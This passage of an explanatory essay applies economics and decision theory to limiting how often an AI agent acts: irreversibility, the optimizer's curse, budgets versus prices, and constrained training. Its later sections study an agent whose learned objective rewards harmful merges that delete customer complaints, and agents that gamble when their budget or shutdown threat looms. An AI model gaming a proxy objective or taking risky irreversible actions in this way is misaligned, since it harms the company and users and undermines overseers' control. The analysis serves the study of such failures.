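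A small example shows the mechanism. An agent faces a fault of size 10 and can remove any amount x of it at a cost of x². Before it can act again, whatever remains will grow or shrink by an uncertain factor ρ, and the company loses the square of the result. The expected loss is x² + E[ρ²](10 − x)², so the best correction is

x = 10E[ρ²]/(1 + E[ρ²]).

If ρ is known to be 1, the agent should remove 5. If ρ averages 1 but has a variance of 1, then E[ρ²] is 2 and the agent should remove 6.7. A larger action reduces the spread of outcomes here because it leaves less of the fault for ρ to multiply, whereas in the heater example it increases the spread.

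Caution can also fail when other people anticipate it. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) models a central bank that plans a weak response to inflation and ends up having to act just as strongly as it would have otherwise, with inflation further from its target. If people need time to recognise the inflationary shock, the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually set the same interest rate. This problem matters less for an agent tidying a database, because the number of duplicate records doesn't depend on what people expect the agent to do.

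An agent might also act to learn what its actions do. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* studies a central bank that has reasons both to be cautious and to experiment. Even with the reason to experiment, the best policy is usually less aggressive than one that ignores uncertainty about the parameters.

Engineers and economists who distrust their models sometimes plan for the worst case, an approach called robust control. Here, too, the result depends on what the agent doesn't know. In the example of the growing fault, an agent that thought ρ could be anything up to 2 would plan for 2 and remove 8 of the 10. In the heater example, suppose each unit of the setting warms the room by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. The setting with the smallest worst-case error is 10, which leaves the room at most 5 degrees off, so the agent no longer makes Brainard's reduction.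 But if the heater might be wired backwards and cool the room, an agent planning for the worst case leaves it off.

In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues represent this choice with a single parameter that shifts the agent's beliefs towards the worst case or the best case. At zero, the agent trusts its beliefs as they are. A pessimistic agent may avoid situations whose consequences it doesn't know, while an optimistic one may explore them. The database agent knows little about how its passes affect other people's work, so its case is closer to the heater with the uncertain wiring than to the growing fault.

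### Waiting before an irreversible act

In all these examples, the agent can correct a mistake later. Suppose instead that it is considering permanently deleting an archive of old invoices. Deleting it now would save 1 in storage this quarter. If nobody ever needs the archive, deletion saves a further 8 in later quarters. If auditors ask for it after it has been deleted, the company loses 12. There is a 30% chance that auditors will ask, and the company will know whether they will by the end of the quarter.

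The expected value of deleting now is 1 + 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 3, so an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits favours deletion. If the agent waits a quarter, it loses the 1, but it can then keep the archive if the auditors want it and delete it otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is 2.6 more than deleting now.

The possible gain of 8 doesn't affect the comparison, because the agent gets it either way. Waiting costs 1 in storage and avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. The agent should compare the neglect cost of a delay with the expected harm the delay would prevent, so here it should delete now only if a quarter's storage costs more than 3.6.

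*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this reasoning into environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes a version in which someone can develop a piece of land now or later but can never restore it. The value of being able to use what one learns by waiting became known as the quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) analysed business investment in a similar way. In their example, a firm can build a widget factory at a cost it can never recover, and the price of widgets will either rise or fall next period. The chance to build later resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

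Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, contrary to Fisher's argument that the two were equivalent. In the archive example, if the agent waited a quarter but learned nothing, the chance to delete later would be worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2. Learning raises that to 5.6, so the quasi-option value is 3.6. Dixit and Pindyck's option value compares the 5.6 from being able to wait with the 3 from having to decide now or never, so it is 5.6 − 3 = 2.6.

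The difference can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose storage costs 2 a quarter, so that deleting the archive now is worth 4. Waiting is still worth 5.6, so the agent should wait. But if it compared the 4 only with the quasi-option value of 3.6, it would delete the archive. Under Traeger's rule, the value of acting now has to exceed the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning anything, a total of 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 here.

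According to the OECD, waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The auditors' decision fits this assumption, because they will make it whatever the agent does. But if the only way to find out who uses a file is to remove it and see who complains, the agent learns nothing by waiting.

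A partial or temporary step can help in that case. The agent could hide the archive for a month or delete a small part of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some standard conclusions change when people can develop land gradually instead of all at once.

The crate in Turner and colleagues' grid world involves the same trade-off, because the agent might later learn the true objective. The argument applies only to acts that nobody can undo, so the database agent has a reason to delay deletions but no similar reason to delay reformatting addresses if a backup can restore them.

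### Acting on estimates that look good

An agent whose estimates are unbiased, too high as often as too low, can still act too often, because it acts on the ones that look good. Suppose it considers many possible changes to the database. Their true values, net of all costs, follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so about 16% would help and the rest would do harm. The agent's estimate for each change equals the true value plus a random error with mean 0 and variance 1.

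True values and errors vary equally here. When an estimate is above the average of −1, half of the difference is therefore error, on average. The best guess of the true value, given an estimate e, is

−1 + ½(e + 1) = (e − 1)/2.

This is positive only if e is above 1. Changes with an estimate of 0.5 lose 0.25 on average, even though the estimate seems to favor acting.

| Rule, for 1,000 possible changes | Changes made | Average estimate | Average true value | Total |
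|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the estimate is above 0 | 240 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −20 |
| Act if the estimate is above 1 | 79 | 1.64 | 0.32 | +25 |
| Act if the true value is above 0 | 159 | not needed | 0.53 | +83 |

With a threshold of 0, the agent expects to gain about 200 but loses 20. With a threshold of 1, it acts a third as often and makes a gain. No agent can use the last rule without knowing the true values, but it shows how much the errors reduce the agent's gain even with the best threshold.

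Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), a decision maker chooses among options that are all worth zero, using estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. The average disappointment, meaning the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised their original figures for this case. When three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

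Considering more actions makes an agent more likely to act. The agent often knows the value of doing nothing fairly well, but its estimate of each action's value has some error. If it considers ten changes that are each worth 1 less than doing nothing, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, there is an 82% chance that at least one change looks better than doing nothing. Shared errors lower this chance, and if all ten estimates were wrong by the same amount, it would be 16%, the same as for a single change.

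The same thing can happen to a system that learns a policy from data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that even when a model is highly accurate on its training data, optimisation can exploit its prediction errors and produce a policy that performs much worse than predicted. It proposes weighing a policy's expected value against the likely strength of the statistical evidence that the policy beats existing practice.

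*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that decisions may be right even when the forecast is too optimistic. That would be the case here if the possible changes were worth zero on average. The best guess would then be e/2, which is positive whenever e is, so the agent would choose correctly but expect twice the gain it got. Because the average is actually −1, the agent also makes wrong choices.

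An agent can also choose wrongly when some estimates have larger errors than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this problem, citing Denrell and Liu (2012). Suppose true values average 0 with a variance of 1. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 implies a true value of about 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 9 implies a true value of about 0.3, so the option with the higher estimate is probably worse.

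Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about how valuable such options usually are. If the prior has mean μ and variance t, and the errors have variance w, the agent should act only when its estimate is above −μw/t. In the database example this threshold is 1, and doubling the error variance would raise it to 2. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions. An agent could estimate them by comparing its past forecasts with recorded results, but an unmeasured cost is missing from both, so the two can match exactly while the company loses money.

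### Reviewing the same act repeatedly

An agent that runs continuously may consider the same irreversible act many times. Suppose deleting the invoice archive would be a mistake, and each time the agent reviews the question it has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. After 50 independent reviews, the chance that it has deleted the archive is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

Each review is 98% reliable, but over many reviews the agent will probably still make the mistake. It can correct a mistaken "no" at the next review, but it can never correct a mistaken "yes".

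*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to many agents instead of many reviews. Each of N agents wants what is best for everyone and can take some action alone. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of thinking it is beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When the action's true value is −1 and each agent's error in estimating it has a standard deviation of 1, that chance reaches about 50% with four agents. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

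Real reviews are rarely independent. If the agent looks at the same evidence with the same program each time, it may repeat its first answer, which would keep the overall risk near 2%. If only five of the 50 reviews involve a fresh judgement, the risk is about 10%. A language model that gives varied answers to the same question could be closer to the independent case, even if it learned nothing new between reviews.

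One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each review. To keep the overall risk at 2%, the agent would have to cut the risk per review to 0.04%. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how a group should adjust its threshold for acting when true values average 0 and both values and errors have a variance of 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

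An agent that reviews its own decisions has an easier remedy, since it can remember its earlier estimates and average them. As the number of estimates grows, their average becomes more accurate, while the highest one becomes more misleading. If deleting the archive is worth −1 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, a single estimate has a 16% chance of being positive, but the average of 50 has almost no chance. The agent could also require two consecutive reviews to favor deletion. If each review has a 2% chance of wrongly favoring it, this rule would reduce the risk of a mistaken deletion over 50 independent reviews from 64% to about 2%, with a short delay when deletion is right. Without a rule like these, waiting for more information could leave the agent worse off, because each review gives it another chance to make the mistake.

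Bostrom and colleagues consider having groups share information, vote by majority or leave the decision to one member, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. One objection they address is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought the amount of it closer to the right level. An agent might likewise be too cautious for other reasons, and a stricter rule for repeated reviews would then make it even more so.

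Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite bias. If any one of 50 independent reviewers can block a useful deletion, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly doing so, at least one will block it 64% of the time.

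## When does a fixed budget of actions beat a price on each action?

The company could allow the database agent 5 passes a week instead of telling it what a pass costs. If everyone knows that a = 100 and c = 4, the agent makes 5 passes either way. It chooses 5 when each pass costs it 4, and it also makes 5 when passes are free but limited to 5, because every pass still reduces the disorder.

The Lagrange multiplier links a budget to a price. It measures how much the best achievable result improves when the limit is loosened slightly. For an agent limited to n passes, one more pass reduces the neglect cost by about a/n². At n = 5 that is 4, the same as the price, and a budget of 10 corresponds to a price of 1. As long as each further action is worth less than the one before, every budget has a price that produces the same behaviour.

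*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) considers whether a planner should give a firm a quota or a price. Weitzman thought that the right price is as hard to name as the right quantity, since in principle both need the same information. He concluded that any advantage of either one must come from missing information.

### A need that only the agent sees

Suppose the neglect cost, a, varies from week to week. It is 25 in a quiet week and 400 in a busy one, and the two are equally likely. The agent can see which kind of week it is, but the company can't. Each pass still costs 4.

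With the correct price, the agent makes 2.5 passes in a quiet week and 10 in a busy one, and the average loss is 50. With a budget and no price, it uses the whole allowance every week. The best allowance depends on the average of a, which is 212.5, and equals √(212.5/4), or about 7.3 passes a week. The company could allow 22 passes every three weeks, in nearly equal portions. The average loss is then 58.3.

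| Arrangement | Passes, quiet week | Passes, busy week | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Budget based on a cost of 4 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 58.3 |
| Price of 1 | 5 | 20 | 62.5 |
| Budget based on a cost of 1 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 72.9 |

A price that is wrong by a factor of k raises the loss by the factor ½(√k + 1/√k) from the last section, in both kinds of week. It does worse than the budget of 7.3 only if it is wrong by a factor of more than about 3.1, which means below 1.28 or above 12.5. But this comparison unfairly favors the budget, because setting it at 7.3 requires knowing the true cost. If the company sets its budget from the belief that a pass costs 1, the budget's loss rises by the same factor, and a price set from the same belief still gives a lower loss.

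A budget beats a price only when it rests on better information than the price does, and not knowing the cost isn't enough to ensure that. The staff who used to tidy the database by hand may remember that about seven times a week worked well, although none of them could say what a single pass cost. The company can use that number directly as a budget. But if it knows that the average of a is 212.5, it can do better by working backwards to a price of 212.5/7² ≈ 4.3. The budget is the better choice only when the company doesn't know enough about the need to make this conversion.

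A budget also beats a price when the agent overestimates the benefit of acting. In the steady case with a = 100, suppose the agent thinks a is 2,500. At the correct price of 4, it makes 25 passes a week and the company loses 104. With a budget of 5 passes, the company loses 40, however high the agent's estimate is. A price of 100 would also limit the agent to 5 passes, but to choose that price the company would have to know that the agent's estimate was 25 times the true value.

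### When each further action does more harm

In these examples, harm grows in proportion to the number of passes, but often it doesn't. If support staff can check the merges from five passes a week but not from ten, nobody catches the mistakes from the later passes.

Weitzman's result covers this case. His firm produces something desirable, such as clean air, at a cost that only the firm knows. For an agent that might act too much, the firm's cost corresponds to the benefit the agent gives up by holding back, and the public's gain from clean air corresponds to the harm avoided by holding back. After x passes, let the benefit of one more pass be m + θ − Bx and the harm from it be h + Hx. Here θ is the part of the need that only the agent sees, with mean zero and variance v, and B and H are the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal harm.

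Under a budget, the agent makes q passes whatever θ is, and the best q is where average marginal benefit equals marginal harm. Under a price, the agent keeps going until the marginal benefit falls to the price. The best price gives q passes on average, but the agent makes θ/B more than that when θ is positive and fewer when it is negative. The y-th pass beyond q is worth θ − (B + H)y after subtracting its harm. Adding this up from y = 0 to θ/B gives θ²(B − H)/(2B²), so the average advantage of the price over the budget is

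v(B − H)/(2B²).

The price is better if marginal benefit is steeper than marginal harm, and the budget is better in the reverse case. Suppose the marginal benefit is 42 − 2x in a busy week and 38 − 2x in a quiet one, so B = 2 and v = 4. Suppose also that the marginal harm is either 25 + x or 5 + 5x. In both cases, the best budget is 5 and the best price is 30.

| Slope of marginal harm | Ideal passes (quiet, busy) | With the price | With the budget | Advantage of the price |
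|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 4.3, 5.7 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | +0.5 |
| H = 5 | 4.7, 5.3 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | −1.5 |

In a busy week, the ideal agent would make θ/(B + H) extra passes. An agent facing a price makes too many, because the price stays at 30 while the harm from each further pass rises, and an agent with a fixed budget makes none. When H = B, the ideal number is exactly halfway between these two responses, and the two errors cause equal losses.

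In the database example with a constant cost per pass, H is zero, so the price had to do better than the budget. Thresholds, such as the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, are the other extreme. Weitzman thought prices were the wrong tool near such a threshold.

A budget is also safer when B is close to zero. Suppose an agent sends sales emails, and each further email brings in about 1 in profit, however many it has already sent. If the price per email is 0.99, it sends as many as it can, but if the price is 1.01, it sends none. A tiny error in the price can cause either outcome, while a limit of 200 emails results in 200 emails. In the formula, the advantage of a price goes to minus infinity as B approaches zero with H fixed. A price has a comparably large advantage only in rare combinations of the two slopes. Weitzman took this as a reason for planners who don't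 know the slopes to prefer quantities, which are less likely to go badly wrong.

He also extended the formula to an agent whose response to a price is uncertain. If the response varies around its average with a relative variance of δ², H(1 + δ²) replaces H. In the first row of the table, the price's advantage falls to zero when δ = 1, so a price is a poor choice for an agent whose reaction to prices nobody has tested. All these formulas treat marginal benefit and marginal harm as straight lines, which is a fair approximation only for moderate changes around q.

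### Uncertainty about the harm itself

The formula doesn't depend on uncertainty about h, the general level of harm, even though that uncertainty is what makes the cost of acting hard to measure. Suppose h turns out to be higher than expected by some amount η. The agent can't see η, so under either a budget or a price it makes q passes on average and suffers the same average loss. Adar and Griffin reached the matching conclusion for pollution in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (1976). They found that when only the damage was uncertain, taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights all gave the same expected surplus.

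A price does worse when harm and need rise together. For example, a sales campaign fills the database with duplicates and also means that more people are using the records when the agent starts merging them. A price then leads the agent to do most in the weeks when each pass does most harm. If s is the covariance between θ and η, the advantage of the price falls by s/B. With H = 1 in the table above, s = 1 is enough to cancel the advantage. If θ and η each have a variance of 4, that is a correlation of only 0.25. If the covariance is negative, for instance because duplicates build up over a holiday while nobody is using the database, the advantage of the price grows.

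Weitzman gave this correction in a footnote. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, disagreed with environmental economists who had treated uncertainty on this side as irrelevant to the choice for two decades. In practice, it would help the company to know when passes do harm, even if it can't find out how much.

### Several agents

A company might run ten agents on ten parts of the database, where the harm depends on the total number of passes. A uniform price then also moves passes to where they are most useful. If the agents' needs are independent, busy weeks for some offset quiet weeks for others, so the total varies little. Weitzman's formula becomes v(B − H/N)/(2B²) for N agents, with B still measured against the total. For H = 5, the advantage of a price rises from −1.5 with one agent to +0.75 with ten.

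That assumes the agents' needs are independent. If their needs all rise and fall together, the agents count as a single agent, and the result returns to −1.5. Copies of one program that all overreact to the same signal would come close to this.

The company could also fix the total number of passes and let the agents trade or share unused ones. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* examines the equivalent for pollution permits and is less favorable to trading than earlier work. It shows that fixed individual quantities can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't close substitutes. A pass over the billing records may not be a substitute for a pass over old marketing contacts, so an agent that sells its allowance for one to an agent working on the other could increase the harm.

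### Mixing a price and a limit

The company can combine a price with a budget. Suppose it wrongly charges 1 a pass but also sets a limit of 10 a week. With a = 25 or 400 as before, the agent makes 5 passes in a quiet week and stops at 10 in a busy one, when the price alone would have allowed 20. The average loss is 52.5, compared with 62.5 for the wrong price alone and 58.3 for the best budget alone. The limit doesn't have to be exact, since any limit from 8 to 12 keeps the average loss at or below 53.5.

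In 1976, Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a softer mix of limits and charges for pollution. Firms hold licences for a certain amount, pay a charge for anything above it and receive a payment for licences they don't use. An agent might similarly get 7 passes a week, earn a credit of 2 for each unused pass and be charged 20 for each extra one. The passes set the normal level of action, the credit discourages waste, and the charge still allows extra actions in an emergency. Some stock exchanges similarly charge traders whose orders far outnumber their trades.

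Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), showed that when marginal costs and benefits are straight lines, the best mixture is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. A penalty weight of zero gives a pure price, and an infinite weight gives a quota. If the uncertainties are independent, the right weight is the slope H. In the example with H = 5, the charge for a further pass would be 30 at the target of 5, 35 at 6 and 25 at 4, and the agent would make the ideal number of passes in both kinds of week. For a single agent, this amounts to charging the true marginal harm. The result is more informative when several agents cause harm jointly and each one's charge can depend only on its own actions.

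A rising charge of this kind requires estimates of both H and the level of harm, so it is less useful to a company that struggles to estimate either. The crude mixture of a low price and a generous limit requires much less estimation.

### Choosing a number from a range

Economists have often recommended a tax equal to the damage that one more unit of an activity does. Baumol and Oates (1971) observed in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that this had rarely proved feasible. The company has the same problem if it knows only that a pass costs between 1 and 100.

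With a = 100, the best number of passes is 10 a week if each pass costs 1, and one a week if each costs 100. The safest budget in relative terms is the geometric mean of those two numbers, √10, or about 3.2 passes a week. Its total cost is 1.74 times the minimum at either end of the range and a smaller multiple in between. Three passes a week would do nearly as well, at no more than 1.82 times the minimum.

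This is the same 1.74 as for a price chosen from a hundredfold range, so the budget does no worse than the price when the need, a, is known. If a could also be anywhere from 25 to 400, the price does better. The agent can see a and adjust its number of passes, so a price of 10 still costs at most 1.74 times the minimum. A budget of 3.2 passes could cost 3.24 times the minimum, because the best number of passes now lies anywhere between 0.5 and 20.

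Minimising the worst ratio is only one way to be careful. A company that wanted to minimise its largest possible loss would plan for a cost of 100 and allow one pass a week, which costs five times the minimum if the true cost is 1. If it thought every cost in the range was equally likely, it would use the average, 50.5, and allow 1.4 passes a week. The ratio rule suits a company that has no idea where in the range the cost lies and no particular reason to fear the upper end.

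### Limits that hold on average and limits that always hold

A budget of 7.3 passes every week did worse than the price because the agent could not move passes from quiet weeks to busy ones. If the budget has to hold only on average, the agent can make 2.9 passes in quiet weeks and 11.7 in busy ones. The average loss then falls from 58.3 to 50.6, close to the loss of 50 under a correct price. The agent behaves as if each pass had a price of 2.9, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the average budget.

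Much of the research on limits in reinforcement learning uses averages of this sort. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximizes its average reward while keeping the average total of some other quantity, such as fuel or the number of actions, below a limit. This is mathematically convenient because the limit turns into a price, and the agent can then learn in the usual way. But an average limit of 5 passes a week permits 50 passes in one week out of ten and none in the others. That is acceptable if 50 passes together do no more than 50 times the harm of one, but it defeats the purpose of the limit if the harm comes from many passes close together.

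The method of Mguni and colleagues keeps a count of remaining actions, so the limit holds with probability one, not just on average. This makes the agent less flexible, but the company can restore some flexibility by setting the limit over a longer period. If the agent can spread 22 passes freely over each three-week block and foresee how busy those weeks will be, the average loss is 53.2. The loss is 58.3 under the strict weekly limit and 50.6 under a limit on the long-run average, so the three-week limit closes about two-thirds of the gap.

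Letting the agent carry unused passes forward indefinitely would add flexibility but allow a large burst later. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, regulators should let firms save permits this way for pollutants that accumulate. The same rule suits the database if the harm comes from a slowly growing stock of wrongly merged records, because the date of each merge then matters little. But saved passes are dangerous if the harm comes from overloading the support staff in a particular week.

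### The case for constraints in machine learning

Engineers often train a neural network to meet a requirement by adding a penalty with a fixed weight to its objective. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that this is usually the wrong default when the requirement is non-negotiable, and that engineers should impose the requirement as a constraint instead.

Part of their argument is that a suitable penalty may not exist, even with full knowledge. They give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level. If the level is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If one replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises cos x + w·sin x, any weight w below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly strict. An agent has the same problem when each action makes the next one more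 valuable. Suppose n actions together are worth n² and the agent can make at most 10. It makes all ten if the price per action is below 10, and none if the price is above 10. If it is instead limited to five actions, it makes five. Weitzman had also noted this exception, in a footnote about cases in which no price supports the desired output.

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many attempts, each a full training run. One test required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero. It took seven runs to find a penalty that came within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constrained method can do it in a single run. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The constrained method hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy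 of 84%, against 74% for the penalty that came closest. The comparison slightly favors the constrained method, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, because a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

Their constrained method is itself a price, but one that moves. After each step, the program raises the price if the network is over the limit and lowers it if the network is under. For the database agent with a budget of 5, the rule might be

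new price = old price + 0.2 × (passes made − 5).

Starting from a price of 1, the agent makes 10 passes, so the price rises to 2. The agent then makes 7.1 passes, and the price rises to 2.4. Eventually the price settles at 4 and the agent at 5 passes. The extra computation added about 5% to the training time in one test and under 2% in the other.

This doesn't solve the company's original problem, because the method finds the price that a budget implies without measuring the harm. The rule sets the price at 4 because the company asked for 5 passes. If the company had asked for 20, the price would have settled at 0.25.

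Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because others can check it and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. This argument carries over well to agents. With a = 100, cutting the price from 4 to 1 has the same effect as raising the limit from 5 passes a week to 10, but a manager is more likely to question the higher limit.

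They acknowledge that a constraint imposes a sharp cutoff where there may be none, and that a penalty may suit soft preferences and proxies for which nobody can name a clear threshold. The number of passes is such a proxy, because the company cares about lost complaints and broken reports, not whether the agent makes 5 passes or 6. They also note that a fixed penalty is simpler to use and often works well enough. Constrained training can oscillate or fail to settle, and the simplest version of their method doesn't converge on the cosine example without a damping term. A network that meets a requirement on its training data may also violate it on new data.

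That last objection has less force against a budget of actions, because a separate program can count the agent's passes as it runs and refuse any beyond the budget. This counter works even if the agent was trained badly, and it is much easier to build than a tool that measures harm. Weitzman made a related point that the pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but it is easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Alex Turner has compared limits and penalties in the same way for an agent's impact on the world.

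### How a budget changes behaviour

The simplest way a fixed budget fails is that the agent runs out of passes when they are most needed. Suppose a faulty import fills the database with duplicates and *a* jumps to 10,000 for a week. An agent that pays 4 a pass makes 50 passes, and the company loses 400. An agent with a budget of 7.3 passes leaves most of the mess, and the company loses about 1,400. If it could make further passes at a charge of 20 each, it would make 22 in total, and the company would lose 537. In an ordinary busy week it would still stop at 7.3, because an eighth pass would be worth less than 20.

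A fixed quantity can also work better than a price in an emergency. Weitzman imagines a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price per flight might bring in too few. The organisers know how many flights they need, so they should fix that number instead. Fixing the number is a mistake for the company, because it doesn't know how many passes it will need next week.

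A budget also makes an agent hoard actions. Suppose the agent has one action left and ten problems will come up before the end of the month. Fixing a problem is worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent has to decide on each problem before it sees the next. The best policy is to fix the first problem only if it is worth more than 0.85, since nine more chances remain. The threshold falls to 0.5 when only one more problem is to come, and to zero for the last problem.

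So the agent ignores a problem worth 0.6 at the start of the month and fixes one worth 0.1 at the end, as departments do when they spend what remains of an annual budget. This is sensible given the limit, but if each action does harm worth 0.4, the agent should fix the first problem and leave the second. Keeping the limit and adding a price of 0.4 per action would prevent the harmful actions at the end of the month, because the threshold could no longer fall below 0.4. The agent would still hold back too often at the start, and correcting that requires a larger allowance.

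Running low on budget can also change an agent's attitude to risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a different kind of budget, a running balance that grows with the agent's rewards and shrinks with its losses. If the balance reaches zero, the task ends. The agent can't lose more than its balance, and any further loss falls on someone else.

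An agent with a large enough balance provably picks the action with the best average reward. When its balance is low and much of the task remains, it can put survival first, because every future reward depends on it. When its balance is low near the end of the task, it can gamble, because it has little future reward to lose.

In their example, an assistant's balance is the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer satisfies them 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an average of 4.5. With one answer left and a balance of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 with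 either answer. Its average is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extremely detailed one, so it picks the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one would be better for the user.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested a similar choice on five language models. Each model started with $1 and in each round could either take a certain $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. With three rounds, a player who never has to repay a debt does best by starting with the coin, which gives an average final balance of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the certain dollar. OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the coin when encouraged to think at length and the certain dollar when prompted to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose the certain dollar. With ten rounds, all five models chose the certain dollar.

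That is suggestive at most. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer it as a qualitative illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also left it unclear whether a player who lost would still owe the other $9, so the models that tossed the coin may only have interpreted the rules to mean that they wouldn't.

A plain count of actions doesn't create the same incentive, because a pass that goes badly uses up no more of the budget than one that goes well. The company would create that incentive if it also shut the agent down for the month after a tenth complaint. After nine complaints, with two days to go, the agent would have almost no reason to avoid a risky bulk deletion. A heavier penalty for the worst outcome wouldn't help in the assistant example, because the assistant's loss already stops at its balance. Raising the reward for asking for more detail, the one option that can't end in disaster,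 does work. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find no guarantee that changing the rewards will prevent the outcome the user fears if every available action could lead to it.

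## What can a limit on acting do if the learned objective is wrong?

In the examples so far, the database agent's objective correctly rewarded a tidier database but left out or misjudged a cost. A learned objective can also be wrong about what counts as tidy. Suppose the company trained the agent on staff ratings of how clean a record looked, and staff tended to rate records with no open complaints higher. The agent may then have learned to treat complaints as disorder, so that a merge that deletes one scores better than an ordinary merge.

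Suppose 100 merges are possible this week. Ninety join true duplicates, and each is worth 1 to the company and adds 1 to the agent's score. Each of the other ten would lose a complaint, so it is worth −5 to the company, but it adds 3 to the agent's score.

| Merges allowed | Value to the company if the agent picks the highest scores | Average value if it picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −50 | +4 |
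| 60 | 0 | +24 |
| 100 | +40 | +40 |

An agent that overlooked the harm would come across the harmful merges by chance, and its first ten merges would gain the company 4 on average. An agent with the wrong objective looks for the harmful merges and does all ten first. A budget of ten merges then loses the company 50, which is worse than setting no limit. An action price of 2 per merge has the same effect, since only the harmful merges score more than 2.

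The example makes unconstrained optimisation look less harmful than it can be, because the agent runs out of harmful merges after ten. If complaints keep coming in, or the agent finds other ways to make records look clean, the harm has no such limit.

### Optimising part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an agent like this keeps acting indefinitely. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, and the paper assumes nothing about its method except that it eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

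Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on the user's attention and on screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy.

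For example, suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the system raises revenue and quality together.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy also raises the true utility at first, because revenue and quality are scarce and the system has more diversity than it needs. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers the true utility by 1.86.

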